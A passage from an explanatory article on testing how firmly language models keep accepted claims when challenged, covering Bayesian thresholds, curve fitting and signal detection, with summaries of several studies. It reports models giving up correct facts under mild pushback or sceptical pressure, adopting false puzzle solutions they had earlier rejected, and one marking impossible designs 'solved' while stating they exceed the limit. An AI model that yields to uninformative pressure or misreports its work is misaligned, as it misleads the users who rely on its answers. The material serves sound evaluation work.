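| GPT-4o-mini, factual | Instructions assign the model a level of confirmation bias | 85% | 36% |
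| Mistral 7B, factual | Basic | 9% | 45% |

Llama 3.2-3B also mostly became more resistant, from a very low starting level. So a tester can't correct for the confidence question by subtracting a fixed amount. Huang and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the question exposes hidden uncertainty, but they did not test them. None of their six models is among the frontier models of 2026.

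Among answers that eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell from message to message before the change. Answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to change. The tester can collect these scores without affecting the test by asking for confidence in one copy of the conversation and challenging the answer in another copy that never asks about confidence.

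Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, then used them for all six models. Llama 3.2-3B may be much less certain on a question that GPT-4o answers confidently, so part of what looks like persuasion could be uncertainty that was there from the start. An experiment should therefore measure each model's own starting confidence.

The choice of evaluation can matter even more than an added question. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published measures of persuasiveness on the same 15 models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5 and ten models they ran on their own machines. The study is only a parallel, because it measured how well models persuade others rather than how easily others persuade them. If all nine measures captured one ability, they should rank the models in a similar order. The average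 rank correlation among the eight reliable measures was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Seven models came first on at least one measure, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused tasks as zero, and when they excluded refusals instead, the average correlation rose to 0.34. On one measure, which asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly more because it was unwilling than because it was unable. It corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, but when it argued as asked, it persuaded its target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

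Grouping the measures by what did the scoring (a judge, a rule or the target's own report) did not explain the disagreement. The type of task seemed to matter more, though eight measures are too few to establish this. Even a technical setting, such as a cap on message length, could reorder the models. On a ninth measure, too unreliable to include among the eight, rankings with and without the cap had a correlation of only 0.21.

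A test of acceptance can have the same problems. A model that refuses to discuss the bridge after a challenge has neither maintained nor withdrawn its acceptance, and counting the refusal as either would confuse reluctance to answer with instability. The safest way to compare two models is to give both the same task, response rule and length limits, and to report refusals separately.

### Five tests of stability

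A tester can check whether acceptance lasts with five tests, in an order that changes a little more each time.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Asks the same question again in a fresh conversation | Stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Asks it in other words that mean the same | Stays the same |
| Neutral re-check | Asks the model to look again, proposing no other answer | Stays the same |
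| Uninformative challenge | Asks "are you sure?" | Stays the same |
| Real counter-evidence | Gives a reason against the claim, of known strength | Falls, and more for a stronger reason |

The order of the follow-ups is for interpreting the results. Each follow-up should be sent in a separate copy of the conversation, because a model that has already been asked "are you sure?" may respond differently to the next one.

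Suppose the model accepted the bridge claim because of the 70% source, and resampling gives a yes again in 75% of runs. A paraphrase gives 73%, which is within the margin of error. After the neutral re-check, the model keeps 85% of its yeses, more than with resampling, because it can see its earlier answer and tends to repeat it. After "Are you sure?" it keeps only 50%. The model can see its earlier answer in both follow-ups and only the wording differs, so the tester can attribute the 35-point difference to the challenge. Comparing the challenge with resampling would have given 25 points, and using no baseline would have given 50.

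It is easy to change a claim's meaning by accident when paraphrasing it. A bridge built in 1780 dates from "before 1900" but not from "the nineteenth century", so a model can consistently accept the first wording and reject the second. A second person should check that each pair of wordings is true in exactly the same circumstances. Challenges also need several wordings, because some may be more likely than others to change a model's answer.

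A model that never changes its answer would pass the first four tests perfectly. The fifth separates stability from stubbornness, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement. After the 70% source, the model should have a credence of 0.7, or odds of 7/3. If an independent source that is right 90% of the time now dates the bridge to after 1900, the odds fall by a factor of 9:

7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27, which is a credence of about 0.21

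A model that still says yes is ignoring good evidence. If the opposing source is right only 70% of the time, the two reports cancel out, leaving a credence of 0.5, and we learn little from either answer.

The same counter-evidence can justify a change in one case and not in another. Suppose the model originally accepted the claim because the 90% source asserted it. A 70% source that disagrees should then lower the model's odds from 9 to 27/7, or its credence from 0.9 to about 0.79, and the model should still answer yes. A tester who expected all counter-evidence to change the answer would wrongly mark this as an error.

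Retention rates from the last two tests are best reported together. A model that keeps 95% of its yes answers after "are you sure?" but 10% after the 90% source disagrees is stable and open to evidence. A model that keeps 98% and 96% is stubborn, even though it scores slightly better on the "are you sure?" test alone.

### Leitgeb's theory and graded belief stability

These tests measure how an answer holds up under questions from outside. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb instead considers how a belief holds up against the agent's other opinions. On a common view, the Lockean thesis, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold. Leitgeb adds that the credence must stay above the threshold when the agent supposes the truth of any other proposition she doesn't disbelieve. She can ignore propositions she rejects. For example, if she is certain that her town never had a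 flood, she can ignore what a flood would imply about the age of its bridge.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn this condition into a score. They illustrate the idea with a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The two beliefs look equally strong, yet the one about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a rival. On Leitgeb's condition, a single proposition that pulls the credence below the threshold is enough to make a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues instead count how many do:

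graded stability = propositions under which the claim stays above the threshold / all other propositions the model doesn't reject

In the bridge example, suppose the threshold is 0.6, the model's credence in the claim is 0.7, and there are ten other propositions that it doesn't reject. Eight of them, such as "the bridge has three arches", leave the credence above 0.6. The credence falls to 0.05 if the model supposes that every bridge in the town dates from after a flood in 1910, and to 0.02 if it supposes that the bridge is made of prestressed concrete. The claim's graded stability is therefore 0.8. A claim that stayed above the threshold under only one of the ten would score 0.1, though Leitgeb's condition classes both claims as unstable.

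The score gives every proposition the same weight, regardless of the probability the model assigns it, and the propositions don't include "are you sure?". A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model will keep its answer in 80% of conversations.

Dies and colleagues calculated the score for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, three each from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen families. The statements were about cities, medicines and word meanings, as in the earlier familiarity study. A probe classified each statement as true, false or neither. The researchers counted the statements classified as true as the model's beliefs, and those classified as true or neither as propositions the model did not reject. To estimate how one proposition affects another, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to its internal activity.

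Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with an average score of 0.88 in the middle-ranking model, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its score. Different models tended to find the same beliefs unusually fragile for their probability, so the rest of the variation is not just noise. It could come from how the models relate one statement to another, or from the statements and the probe, which all the models shared.

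To test whether the score predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. Each model judged a statement true or false, and a user then challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, the researchers recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved. In each of the three domains, the less stable beliefs moved more on average for 10 of the 12 models.

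This evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. The 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, lay wholly below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The typical difference was 1 to 3 percentage points of movement per challenge. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a belief that gained support under challenge looks as unstable as one that lost it.

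Probes add their own uncertainty. Dies and colleagues set the belief threshold at the lowest probability that the probe gave to any statement it classed as true. With three classes, that can be as low as one third, much lower than most people would require for belief. A second method of estimating the effect of one proposition on another ranked the beliefs similarly but pushed most scores towards 1, and scores from one of the alternative probes were less consistently linked with behaviour. A tester can reasonably use the scores to rank beliefs within one model and one probe, but a 0.8 from one probe isn't comparable with a 0.8 from another. A high score also doesn't make a belief reliable because, as Dies and colleagues point out, an error that withstood all counter-evidence would be highly stable.

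### The same answer on more or less evidence

A belief can also be fragile because little evidence supports it, as in the earlier comparison of two coin tosses with forty. If every bias was equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives this formula after k heads in n tosses:

probability of heads on the next toss = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Four heads in eight tosses and 32 heads in 64 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. Suppose that 12 of the next 16 tosses land heads. The short record becomes 16 heads in 24, which gives 17/26, or 0.65. The long one becomes 44 heads in 80, which gives 45/82, or 0.55. Before those 16 tosses, no question about the current estimate, including "are you sure?", could have distinguished the two beliefs, because both estimates should stay at 0.5 until new evidence arrives.

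Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine open models. The three smallest were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the next three were Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3-32B, and the largest were three Qwen models with 122 to 397 billion parameters. When the three smallest saw a tally of the earlier tosses, they gave it nearly the same weight, equal to a few dozen new tosses, whether it covered 8 tosses or 64. In five of the six models below 100 billion parameters, when a tally and a full record of the same tosses led to the same estimate, 16 new tosses moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. Which format gave the more stable estimate varied by model.

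The wording of the final question also mattered. Li and colleagues asked two questions that have the same answer under Bayes' rule. When asked one, the model stuck to a rate that a source had reported, whatever new evidence it was given. When asked the other, it gave the reported rate as much weight as 54 tosses. A tester who asked only the first question would call the model stubborn, so it is worth testing counter-evidence with at least two forms of the question first.

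### Long conversations and well-established facts

Claims about invented bridges show how a model handles evidence when it has no prior knowledge. When a model is asked about well-established facts, its prior knowledge should keep its answers almost unchanged. Sokol and colleagues tested how stable models' answers are on five such facts: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings took place, that evolution is real, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain. They compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. The earlier models include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini. The later ones include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

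Each conversation opened with a false claim, which the model rejected, and continued with 20 turns of pressure. Some turns were appeals to friendship and trust, and others were arguments that the model can't verify its sources or that its convictions are only statistical patterns from its training. Such arguments are elaborate versions of an uninformative challenge. They apply equally to true and false claims, so their strength as evidence about the shape of the Earth is close to 1.

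At some point, every model either endorsed a false claim or suspended judgement about the fact. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. Several of the later models resisted those appeals, and some stalled or refused to continue rather than give up the fact. Sceptical arguments eventually persuaded the later models, which first conceded a general point about the limits of their knowledge, then applied it to the particular fact.

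The scoring rule makes these results hard to turn into a rate. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of the five runs. If a model gives way at some turn in 10% of runs, at least one of five runs will show it 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

For a model that gives way in half the runs, the figure is 97%. A model that lapses once can therefore get the same mark as one that lapses regularly. The published results also combine endorsement with suspension, which the definitions separate, so they don't show how often a model said that the Earth is flat. They do show that each model, in at least one conversation, gave up a fact without a specific reason against it. This is evidence that the models don't hold these facts immovably, but it doesn't show that they hold them no more firmly than ordinary claims, which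 Sokol and colleagues did not test for comparison.

A larger test of established facts comes from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that University College London researchers wrote for UNESCO and presented at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. Its experiments covered up to 33 models, and one tested how 15 of them respond when users dispute correct answers. All 15 eventually accepted false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. The models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disagreed. The press figures are for the group as a whole, so they can't show whether a few weak models account for most of the fall.

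News outlets differ on how quickly the models abandoned correct answers. IBTimes UK reports that eight in ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. The accuracy figures fit the IBTimes version better. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points from about 90%, so models lost a little over a third of their correct answers. If eight in ten of those losses came at the first objection, mild disagreement removed about 28 to 31% of the correct answers. If it had removed 80%, accuracy would have fallen by some 70 points, unless the models later returned to most of the facts they had abandoned.

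Even a loss of 28 to 31% is not entirely due to disagreement if the models would have changed some answers anyway. In the study by Basta and colleagues, a neutral request to double-check changed up to 21% of correct answers, depending on the model. Hindustan Times adds that the researchers also presented plausible-sounding fabrications. Unlike mild disagreement, a made-up finding gives the model a reason to change its answer, even if a bad one, so a figure that combines the two doesn't measure how often answers survive uninformative challenges.

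The report also found that even the strongest models were right only 71 to 77% of the time when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim. So in the test with real counter-evidence, a model that keeps its answer after strong counter-evidence may have misread which way the evidence points. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim helps distinguish a misreading from a failure to update on evidence it read correctly.

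## Estimating how much evidence acceptance and stability require

After recording acceptance and survival at several strengths of evidence, the tester has to find the strength at which each reaches the chosen share of runs. Raw percentages are unreliable because a few odd runs can make a 60% reliable source score higher than a 70% reliable one. A safer method is to fit a smooth curve to each measure's results across all strengths and find where it crosses the chosen share.

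### Two curves for the bridge

Acceptance usually rises in an S shape. It stays low for poor reasons, climbs over some range and then levels off. Four numbers describe such a curve:

share accepted = floor + (1 − floor − lapse) / (1 + e^(−slope × (strength − midpoint)))

Evidence strength is in log-odds. The floor is the share of runs in which the model accepts the claim without any reason to. Testers can estimate it by including sources that are right less than half the time, since their endorsement counts against the claim. The lapse rate is the share of runs in which the model fails to accept the claim even on overwhelming evidence, perhaps because it misreads the question. The ceiling is 1 minus the lapse rate. The midpoint is the strength at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the slope is how steeply the curve rises there.

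The data in the table below are invented. They cover 50 claims like the one about the bridge, each run 20 times at each evidence strength, for 1,000 runs per row.

| Source accuracy | Strength (log-odds) | Runs accepted, of 1,000 | Accepted runs kept after "are you sure?" | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| 50% | 0 | 260 | 94 | 36% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 440 | 185 | 42% |
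| 70% | 0.85 | 750 | 375 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 920 | 552 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 950 | 713 | 75% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 950 | 798 | 84% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 950 | 884 | 93% |

An acceptance curve with a floor of 0.20, a lapse rate of 0.05, a midpoint of 0.60 and a slope of 4 fits these numbers closely. A second curve describes survival, the share of accepted runs that the model keeps. It has the same floor and lapse rate, but its midpoint is 1.24 and its slope only 1.05. Solving the equation for strength gives the threshold at any cut-off:

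threshold = midpoint + ln((cut-off − floor) / (1 − lapse − cut-off)) / slope

At a cut-off of 0.75, the logarithm is ln(0.55/0.20), or about 1.01. The acceptance threshold is 0.60 + 1.01/4, or 0.85, and the stability threshold is 1.24 + 1.01/1.05, or 2.20. The evidence gap is 1.35. Since e^1.35 is about 3.9, keeping the claim requires evidence about 3.9 times as strong as accepting it does.

The neutral re-check needs its own curve. In the earlier example, the model kept 85% of its yes answers on the 70% source when it was only asked to look again. That is above the 75% cut-off, so the re-check curve crosses the cut-off at or below the acceptance threshold and leaves no gap. The gap of 1.35 under challenge is therefore due to the challenge rather than ordinary wavering.

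There seems to be no published study that reports the evidence gap as a single number, although separate studies have measured its parts. For the curve itself, a good model is Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, which concerns the rejection of impossible engineering designs rather than the acceptance of claims. Yang and Wang gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, with a load or speed set at a known percentage above or below the point of collapse. They then fitted the share of impossible designs that a model rejected:

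share rejected = floor + (1 − floor − lapse) × Φ((log₁₀ excess − log₁₀ midpoint) / width)

The excess is how far the design goes beyond the limit, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is also S-shaped. The floor was measured directly, because it equals the share of sound designs that the model wrongly rejected. Sound designs serve the same purpose here as worthless reasons do in a test of acceptance.

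### Errors that create a gap

The simplest mistake is to use different cut-offs for the two curves. If the tester calls a claim accepted once half the runs say yes, but stable only once three-quarters survive, the acceptance threshold falls to 0.50 and the gap grows from 1.35 to 1.70. This rule would produce a gap of 0.35 even if the survival curve were identical to the acceptance curve. The tester can easily catch the error by recalculating the gap at several shared cut-offs. With the invented numbers, the gap is 0.35 at a cut-off of 50%, 1.35 at 75% and 2.49 at 90%, because survival rises much more slowly than acceptance. Even a correctly calculated gap therefore means little without its cut-off, and the tester should publish both curves.

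Changing the question between curves distorts the comparison, just as changing the cut-off does. On a set of new designs, Yang and Wang found that Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible ones when it had to give a full solution and mark the whole problem "solved" or "cannot solve". It rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible, and it rejected no sound designs under either format. If each curve used a different format, this difference would appear as a gap between the curves.

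Survival has a further problem, which is that it includes only the runs in which the model said yes. The mix of claims in those runs changes with the strength of the reason. Suppose half the claims are about familiar subjects and half about obscure ones, with 100 runs of each:

| | Familiar: accepted, then kept | Obscure: accepted, then kept | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% source | 60, then 48 (80%) | 10, then 4 (40%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
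| 80% source | 90, then 81 (90%) | 80, then 40 (50%) | 121 of 170 (71%) |

The better source made both kinds of claim more stable, but overall survival fell because it also led the model to accept many fragile claims. A survival curve that stays flat or dips while acceptance rises is a sign of this. Calculating survival for each claim and weighting all claims equally corrects the problem, giving 60% for the weak source and 70% for the better one. The selection here makes the weak source look better and would hide part of a gap. It would exaggerate the gap if the claims the model accepted most readily were also those it dropped most readily.

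Selection creates a gap more directly when the tester keeps raising the strength until the model first says yes, and records that strength as the point of acceptance. With the shares in the invented table, a model that starts at the 50% source has a 59% chance of having said yes at least once by the time it has heard the 60% source:

1 − 0.74 × 0.56 ≈ 0.59

Yet the model accepts the claim on the 60% source in only 44% of fresh runs. Some of the early acceptances are due to chance, and the model tends to reverse them at the next question, whatever that question is. A sign of this is that about as many acceptances are lost in fresh runs with the same reason as after the challenge. Running every strength in full, even after a weaker one has succeeded, avoids the problem.

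Fitting software can report a threshold even when the measured rates never reach the cut-off. Suppose survival is 50% with the 70% source, 65% with the 80% source and 70% with both the 90% and the 95% source. Survival has levelled off below 75%, so these data contain no stability threshold. But a curve without a lapse rate has to climb to 100%, and one fitted to these four points would cross 75% at a strength of about 3.2, which corresponds to a source that is right 96% of the time. Subtracting an acceptance threshold of 0.85 would then give a gap of about 2.4 that the data don't support. The same thing happened in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which fitted curves to models' answers about whether to use a tool. For 9 of the 21 models whose curves could be placed reliably, the fitted curve crossed one half although the share of yes answers never reached it.

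Fitting a lapse rate does not solve the problem if the tested range is too short. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted or failed to reject all 20 of Yang and Wang's main impossible beams, including those loaded to 30% beyond collapse. These counts fit a model with a lapse rate near 100%, but they also fit one that begins to reject beams at 40% beyond collapse. Yang and Wang label such parameters "not estimable". For a threshold beyond the range, the tester can report a bound, such as "above 2.94".

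Testing too few strengths can turn a trivial difference into a large gap. Suppose that with the 70% source, acceptance just passes at 76% and survival just fails at 74%, and that both pass easily with the next source tested, the 90% one. A tester who uses the weakest passing source to set each threshold will record 0.85 for acceptance and 2.20 for survival. The gap is 1.35, the same as in the main example, but it comes from a difference of two percentage points.

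Fitting a curve doesn't help much if the rise falls between two neighbouring tested strengths. In one of Yang and Wang's sets, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of six beams loaded 0.03% beyond collapse and all six loaded 0.1% beyond it. A step anywhere between those two values fits equally well, so Yang and Wang report the two tested values that bracket the transition alongside any fitted midpoint. A tester who finds such a jump can test more strengths in between, for example sources that are right 74%, 78%, 82% and 86% of the time.

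### Intervals from whole claims

The invented table has 1,000 runs per row, but they come from only 50 claims, and runs on the same claim tend to give the same result. If the correlation between two runs on the same claim is 0.3, twenty runs on one claim provide about as much information as three runs on different claims. The 1,000 runs are then equivalent to about 150 independent runs, and the margin of error on a share of 75% is about 7 percentage points instead of 2.7.

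To account for this, the tester resamples whole claims:

1. Draw 50 claims at random from the 50, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn claim, take all its runs at every strength, including the follow-ups.
3. Fit both curves to this new set and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Both curves have to come from the same draw, since the model may also readily keep the claims it readily accepts. In some draws the survival curve may never reach 75%. The tester should count the gap in those draws as larger than any tested, because leaving them out would make the interval too narrow. If they make up more than 2.5% of the draws, the interval has no upper end.

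The stability threshold will usually be less certain than the acceptance threshold. At the crossing point, the acceptance curve in the example rises by about 59 percentage points per unit of log-odds, and the survival curve by about 15. An error of 7 points therefore shifts the acceptance threshold by about 0.1 and the stability threshold by almost 0.5. Extra claims are most useful where survival is near the cut-off.

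Dong and colleagues also resampled whole situations, because many questions shared a situation. The agreement between slopes from two random halves of the data was 0.96 when they split the questions by tool and 0.91 when they kept each situation together. Both figures are high, but splitting by tool made the slope look more reliable than it was. Neither this check nor the interval for the gap shows whether a result carries over to other topics, which needs a separate test.

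### What an ideal reasoner would show

Suppose an ideal reasoner starts at a credence of 0.5 and accepts a claim whenever its credence is at least 0.7. A source that is right 70% of the time raises its credence to 0.7, so it accepts every claim from sources at least that accurate and none from weaker ones. An uninformative challenge does not change its credence, so it keeps every claim it has accepted. The acceptance and stability thresholds are therefore both 0.85 in log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3), and the gap between them is zero.

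Randomness alone doesn't create a gap. Suppose a reasoner answers yes with a probability equal to its credence, drawing afresh for each reply. When the source is right 75% of the time, a strength of 1.10, it accepts in 75% of runs. At the same strength, it keeps 75% of those yeses after a challenge, so its gap is zero even though it looks unsteady. A low acceptance threshold alone doesn't show that a model is at fault either, because reasonable people require different amounts of evidence before saying yes.

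A gap appears if the reasoner treats "are you sure?" as evidence against the claim. Suppose it subtracts a fixed amount d from its log-odds each time it is asked. To stay above its bar afterwards, it must start more than d above it, so the gap equals d. On this reading, the model in the bridge example responds as if users were 3.9 times as likely to ask the question when the claim is false as when it is true. A tester can then ask whether that ratio is plausible for the user in question.

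### How much of its earlier opinion a model keeps

Bayes' rule adds the strength of new evidence to the whole of the earlier log-odds. Language models seem to add it to only a part. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose this law:

final log-odds = weight × prior log-odds + push from the evidence

The log-odds here compare two possible answers to a problem, usually a proposed answer and the correct one. For an ideal reasoner, the weight is 1, and the push depends only on how reliable the source is and how likely it is to make that particular mistake. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the push equals the logarithm of the strength formula given earlier. A weight below 1 means the model discounts its earlier judgment.

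Kawada and Kellis illustrate the setting with a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. Suppose the model initially finds 127 twenty times as likely as 137, so the log-odds of 137 are −3.0, and the calculator's report has a strength of 9, or 2.20 in log-odds. The ideal result is −3.0 + 2.2 = −0.8, which gives 137 a probability of 0.31 against 127. If the model instead gives its initial log-odds a weight of 0.4, the result is −1.2 + 2.2 = +1.0, and the probability of 137 rises to 0.73. The report is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model underweighting its initial opinion.

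Kawada and Kellis measured the probability a model gave to each of several answers before it saw any suggestion. They then suggested those answers one at a time and plotted the final log-odds against the prior log-odds. The slope of the line is the weight. In nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the weight on arithmetic was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower in every model when the suggestion came as a tool result than when it came from a user. For Gemma-4-E4B, it was 0.60 for user suggestions and zero for tool results. The models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

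The law is approximate because it assumes that the evidence pushes only the proposed answer, while some of the push also reached the correct answer and other answers near the proposed one. A model's initial opinion also still affects which answers it adopts, even when its weight is low. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone suggested it, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers that it had been less likely to give.

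The tester can't estimate the weight from claims that start at a credence of 0.5, because their prior log-odds are zero and any weight times zero is zero. Those claims are the right ones for measuring the push. To estimate the weight as well, the tester needs some claims that start at, say, 0.2 and 0.8.

The weight may also help explain why a model drops a claim. By the time the user asks "are you sure?", the effect of the first reason is part of the model's prior opinion. If the question provides no evidence either way but the model still multiplies its prior log-odds by 0.5, a credence of 0.7 falls to 0.60 and a credence of 0.9 to 0.75. In the bridge example, a weight of 0.39 would be enough to produce the whole gap, since 2.20 × 0.39 is about 0.85. This weight is within the range measured on arithmetic. Kawada and Kellis did not test questions that propose no answer, so this is an extrapolation,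 but the curves offer a way to check it. A fixed drop in log-odds would shift the survival curve to the right without changing its slope, whereas multiplying by a weight below 1 would also make it flatter. The survival curve in the invented table is much flatter than the acceptance curve, which favours the explanation based on the weight.

They did test two suggestions in a row, and the results broadly fit the law. When both suggestions proposed the same answer, the second added less than the first because it also reduced the first one's effect. This reduction was smaller than the law predicts in seven of the nine models and larger in two Llama models. When the two suggestions came in different kinds of message, the later one had more influence.

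### Adopting an answer after rejecting it

The most awkward result for any measure of acceptance comes from logic puzzles in which a model must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. A solution is much easier to check than to find. Kawada and Kellis first asked twelve models to check proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. When the models had room to work through the check, eleven rejected at least 90% of these false solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate runs, the models were asked to solve the puzzles, with the same false solutions offered as suggestions from a user or a tool. The models adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions they had rejected when checking, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all the false solutions, adopted all of them.

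Part of the contrast may come from how much the models worked through the problems before answering. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. A model that answers the puzzle without working through it may therefore never find the flaw. On physics and biology problems, ten models each used a median of 33 or fewer of the 4,096 tokens available for working. The exception, Gemma-4-31B, adopted wrong suggestions in 45% of cases when it worked briefly and 21% when it worked at length.

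Even so, the experiment shows that the acceptance threshold depends on what the tester asks the model to do with a claim. A model may need a strong reason to call the bridge claim true and almost none to use it while writing a history of the town. Yang and Wang found the same pattern in Claude Opus 5, a frontier model. In some replies, it stated that the load exceeded the limit and then marked the problem "solved". A tester who cares about what a model does with claims should estimate both thresholds on a task that uses those claims.

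### When only the direction of the evidence counts

A threshold in log-odds makes sense only if the model responds to how strong a reason is. Dong and colleagues tested the corresponding assumption for decisions to act, rather than for beliefs about claims. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal, and yes is the right answer for any score above zero. For each of 44 open models, they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers as a function of this score. The curve's slope measures how well the model distinguishes helpful actions from the rest, and the score at which the curve crosses one half measures how ready the model is to act.

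The models' answers depended on the sign of the evidence but not on its size. The median share of yes answers was 13 to 17% for harmful actions, 40% for actions with a score of zero and 43 to 52% for helpful actions. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and a step function predicted new answers about as well as the S-shaped curve.

If a model treated reasons for claims in this way, its thresholds would be close to meaningless. Suppose it accepts a claim in 80% of runs when the source is more accurate than a coin flip, and in 20% otherwise. Its acceptance threshold at a 75% cut-off is then barely above zero. If the upper level were 70% instead of 80%, the model would have no threshold at that cut-off, though its behaviour would hardly have changed. Before reporting a gap, the tester should check whether the S-shaped curve predicts claims left out of the fit better than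 a step does. If it doesn't, the heights of the two levels describe the model better than any threshold.

Models may still be able to respond to degrees of evidence, even though they ignored the size of the score in these questions. A small improvement warranted a yes just as much as a large one, so a perfect model would have ignored the size too. The questions also conveyed the size only through the nature of the tool and an adverb such as "slightly" or "dangerously". The models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's stated accuracy, though three levels of accuracy are too few to show the shape of the response.

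Dong and colleagues also showed that the crossing point can move independently of the slope. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity they had shifted towards answering yes. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.33 to −2.11, with no significant change in slope. So a model that has become harder to persuade hasn't necessarily become better at judging reasons.

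Some of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, such as by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for "no" raises the crossing point under one wording and lowers it by the same amount under the other, so the average of the two crossing points is the real threshold and half their difference is the size of the preference. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance.

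The same preference can distort an evidence gap if the wording changes between the two curves. For example, the tester might first ask "Is the claim true?" and later "Do you want to change your answer?". A yes to the first question counts as acceptance, but the claim survives the second only if the model says no. A model that tends to say yes will therefore seem easy to persuade and quick to back down, and will show a gap unrelated to evidence.

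## Checking that the model tells good reasons from bad ones

To check that a model responds to reasons, the tester has to challenge it in the same words when it is right and when it is wrong, and compare how often it changes its answer. A low rate of change isn't enough, because a model that never changes its answers also keeps the wrong ones.

### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a listener heard a faint tone. Applied to challenges, a hit occurs when the model yields to a user who is right, and a false alarm when it yields to a user who is wrong. If H is the share of correct challenges to which the model yields and F the share of wrong ones, two numbers summarise its behaviour:

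d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

The theory assumes that the model's confidence that the user is right varies from question to question, and is higher on average when the user is right than when the user is wrong. The model concedes whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages, so a model with a d' of zero concedes equally often to right and wrong users. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the model tends to concede, and a positive c means it tends not to.

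Consider two invented models:

| | Yields to correct challenges | Yields to wrong challenges | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Model B | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |

For model A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, which gives a d' of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. The two models tell correct challenges from wrong ones almost equally well, although a tester who counted only lost correct answers would find model A almost four times as easy to mislead. If model A became more reluctant to yield, with its c rising to 0.43 and its d' unchanged, it would yield to 53% of correct challenges and 17% of wrong ones, nearly the same as model B.

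The formulas also work for a model's first acceptance of a claim, before any challenge. In the invented bridge example, the model accepted the claim in 95% of runs when the source was right 90% of the time, and in 26% of runs when the source was no better than a coin flip. If we treat the first rate as hits and the second as false alarms, d', which measures sensitivity to evidence, is 2.29, and c, which measures readiness to concede, is −0.50.

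### Seven models under pressure

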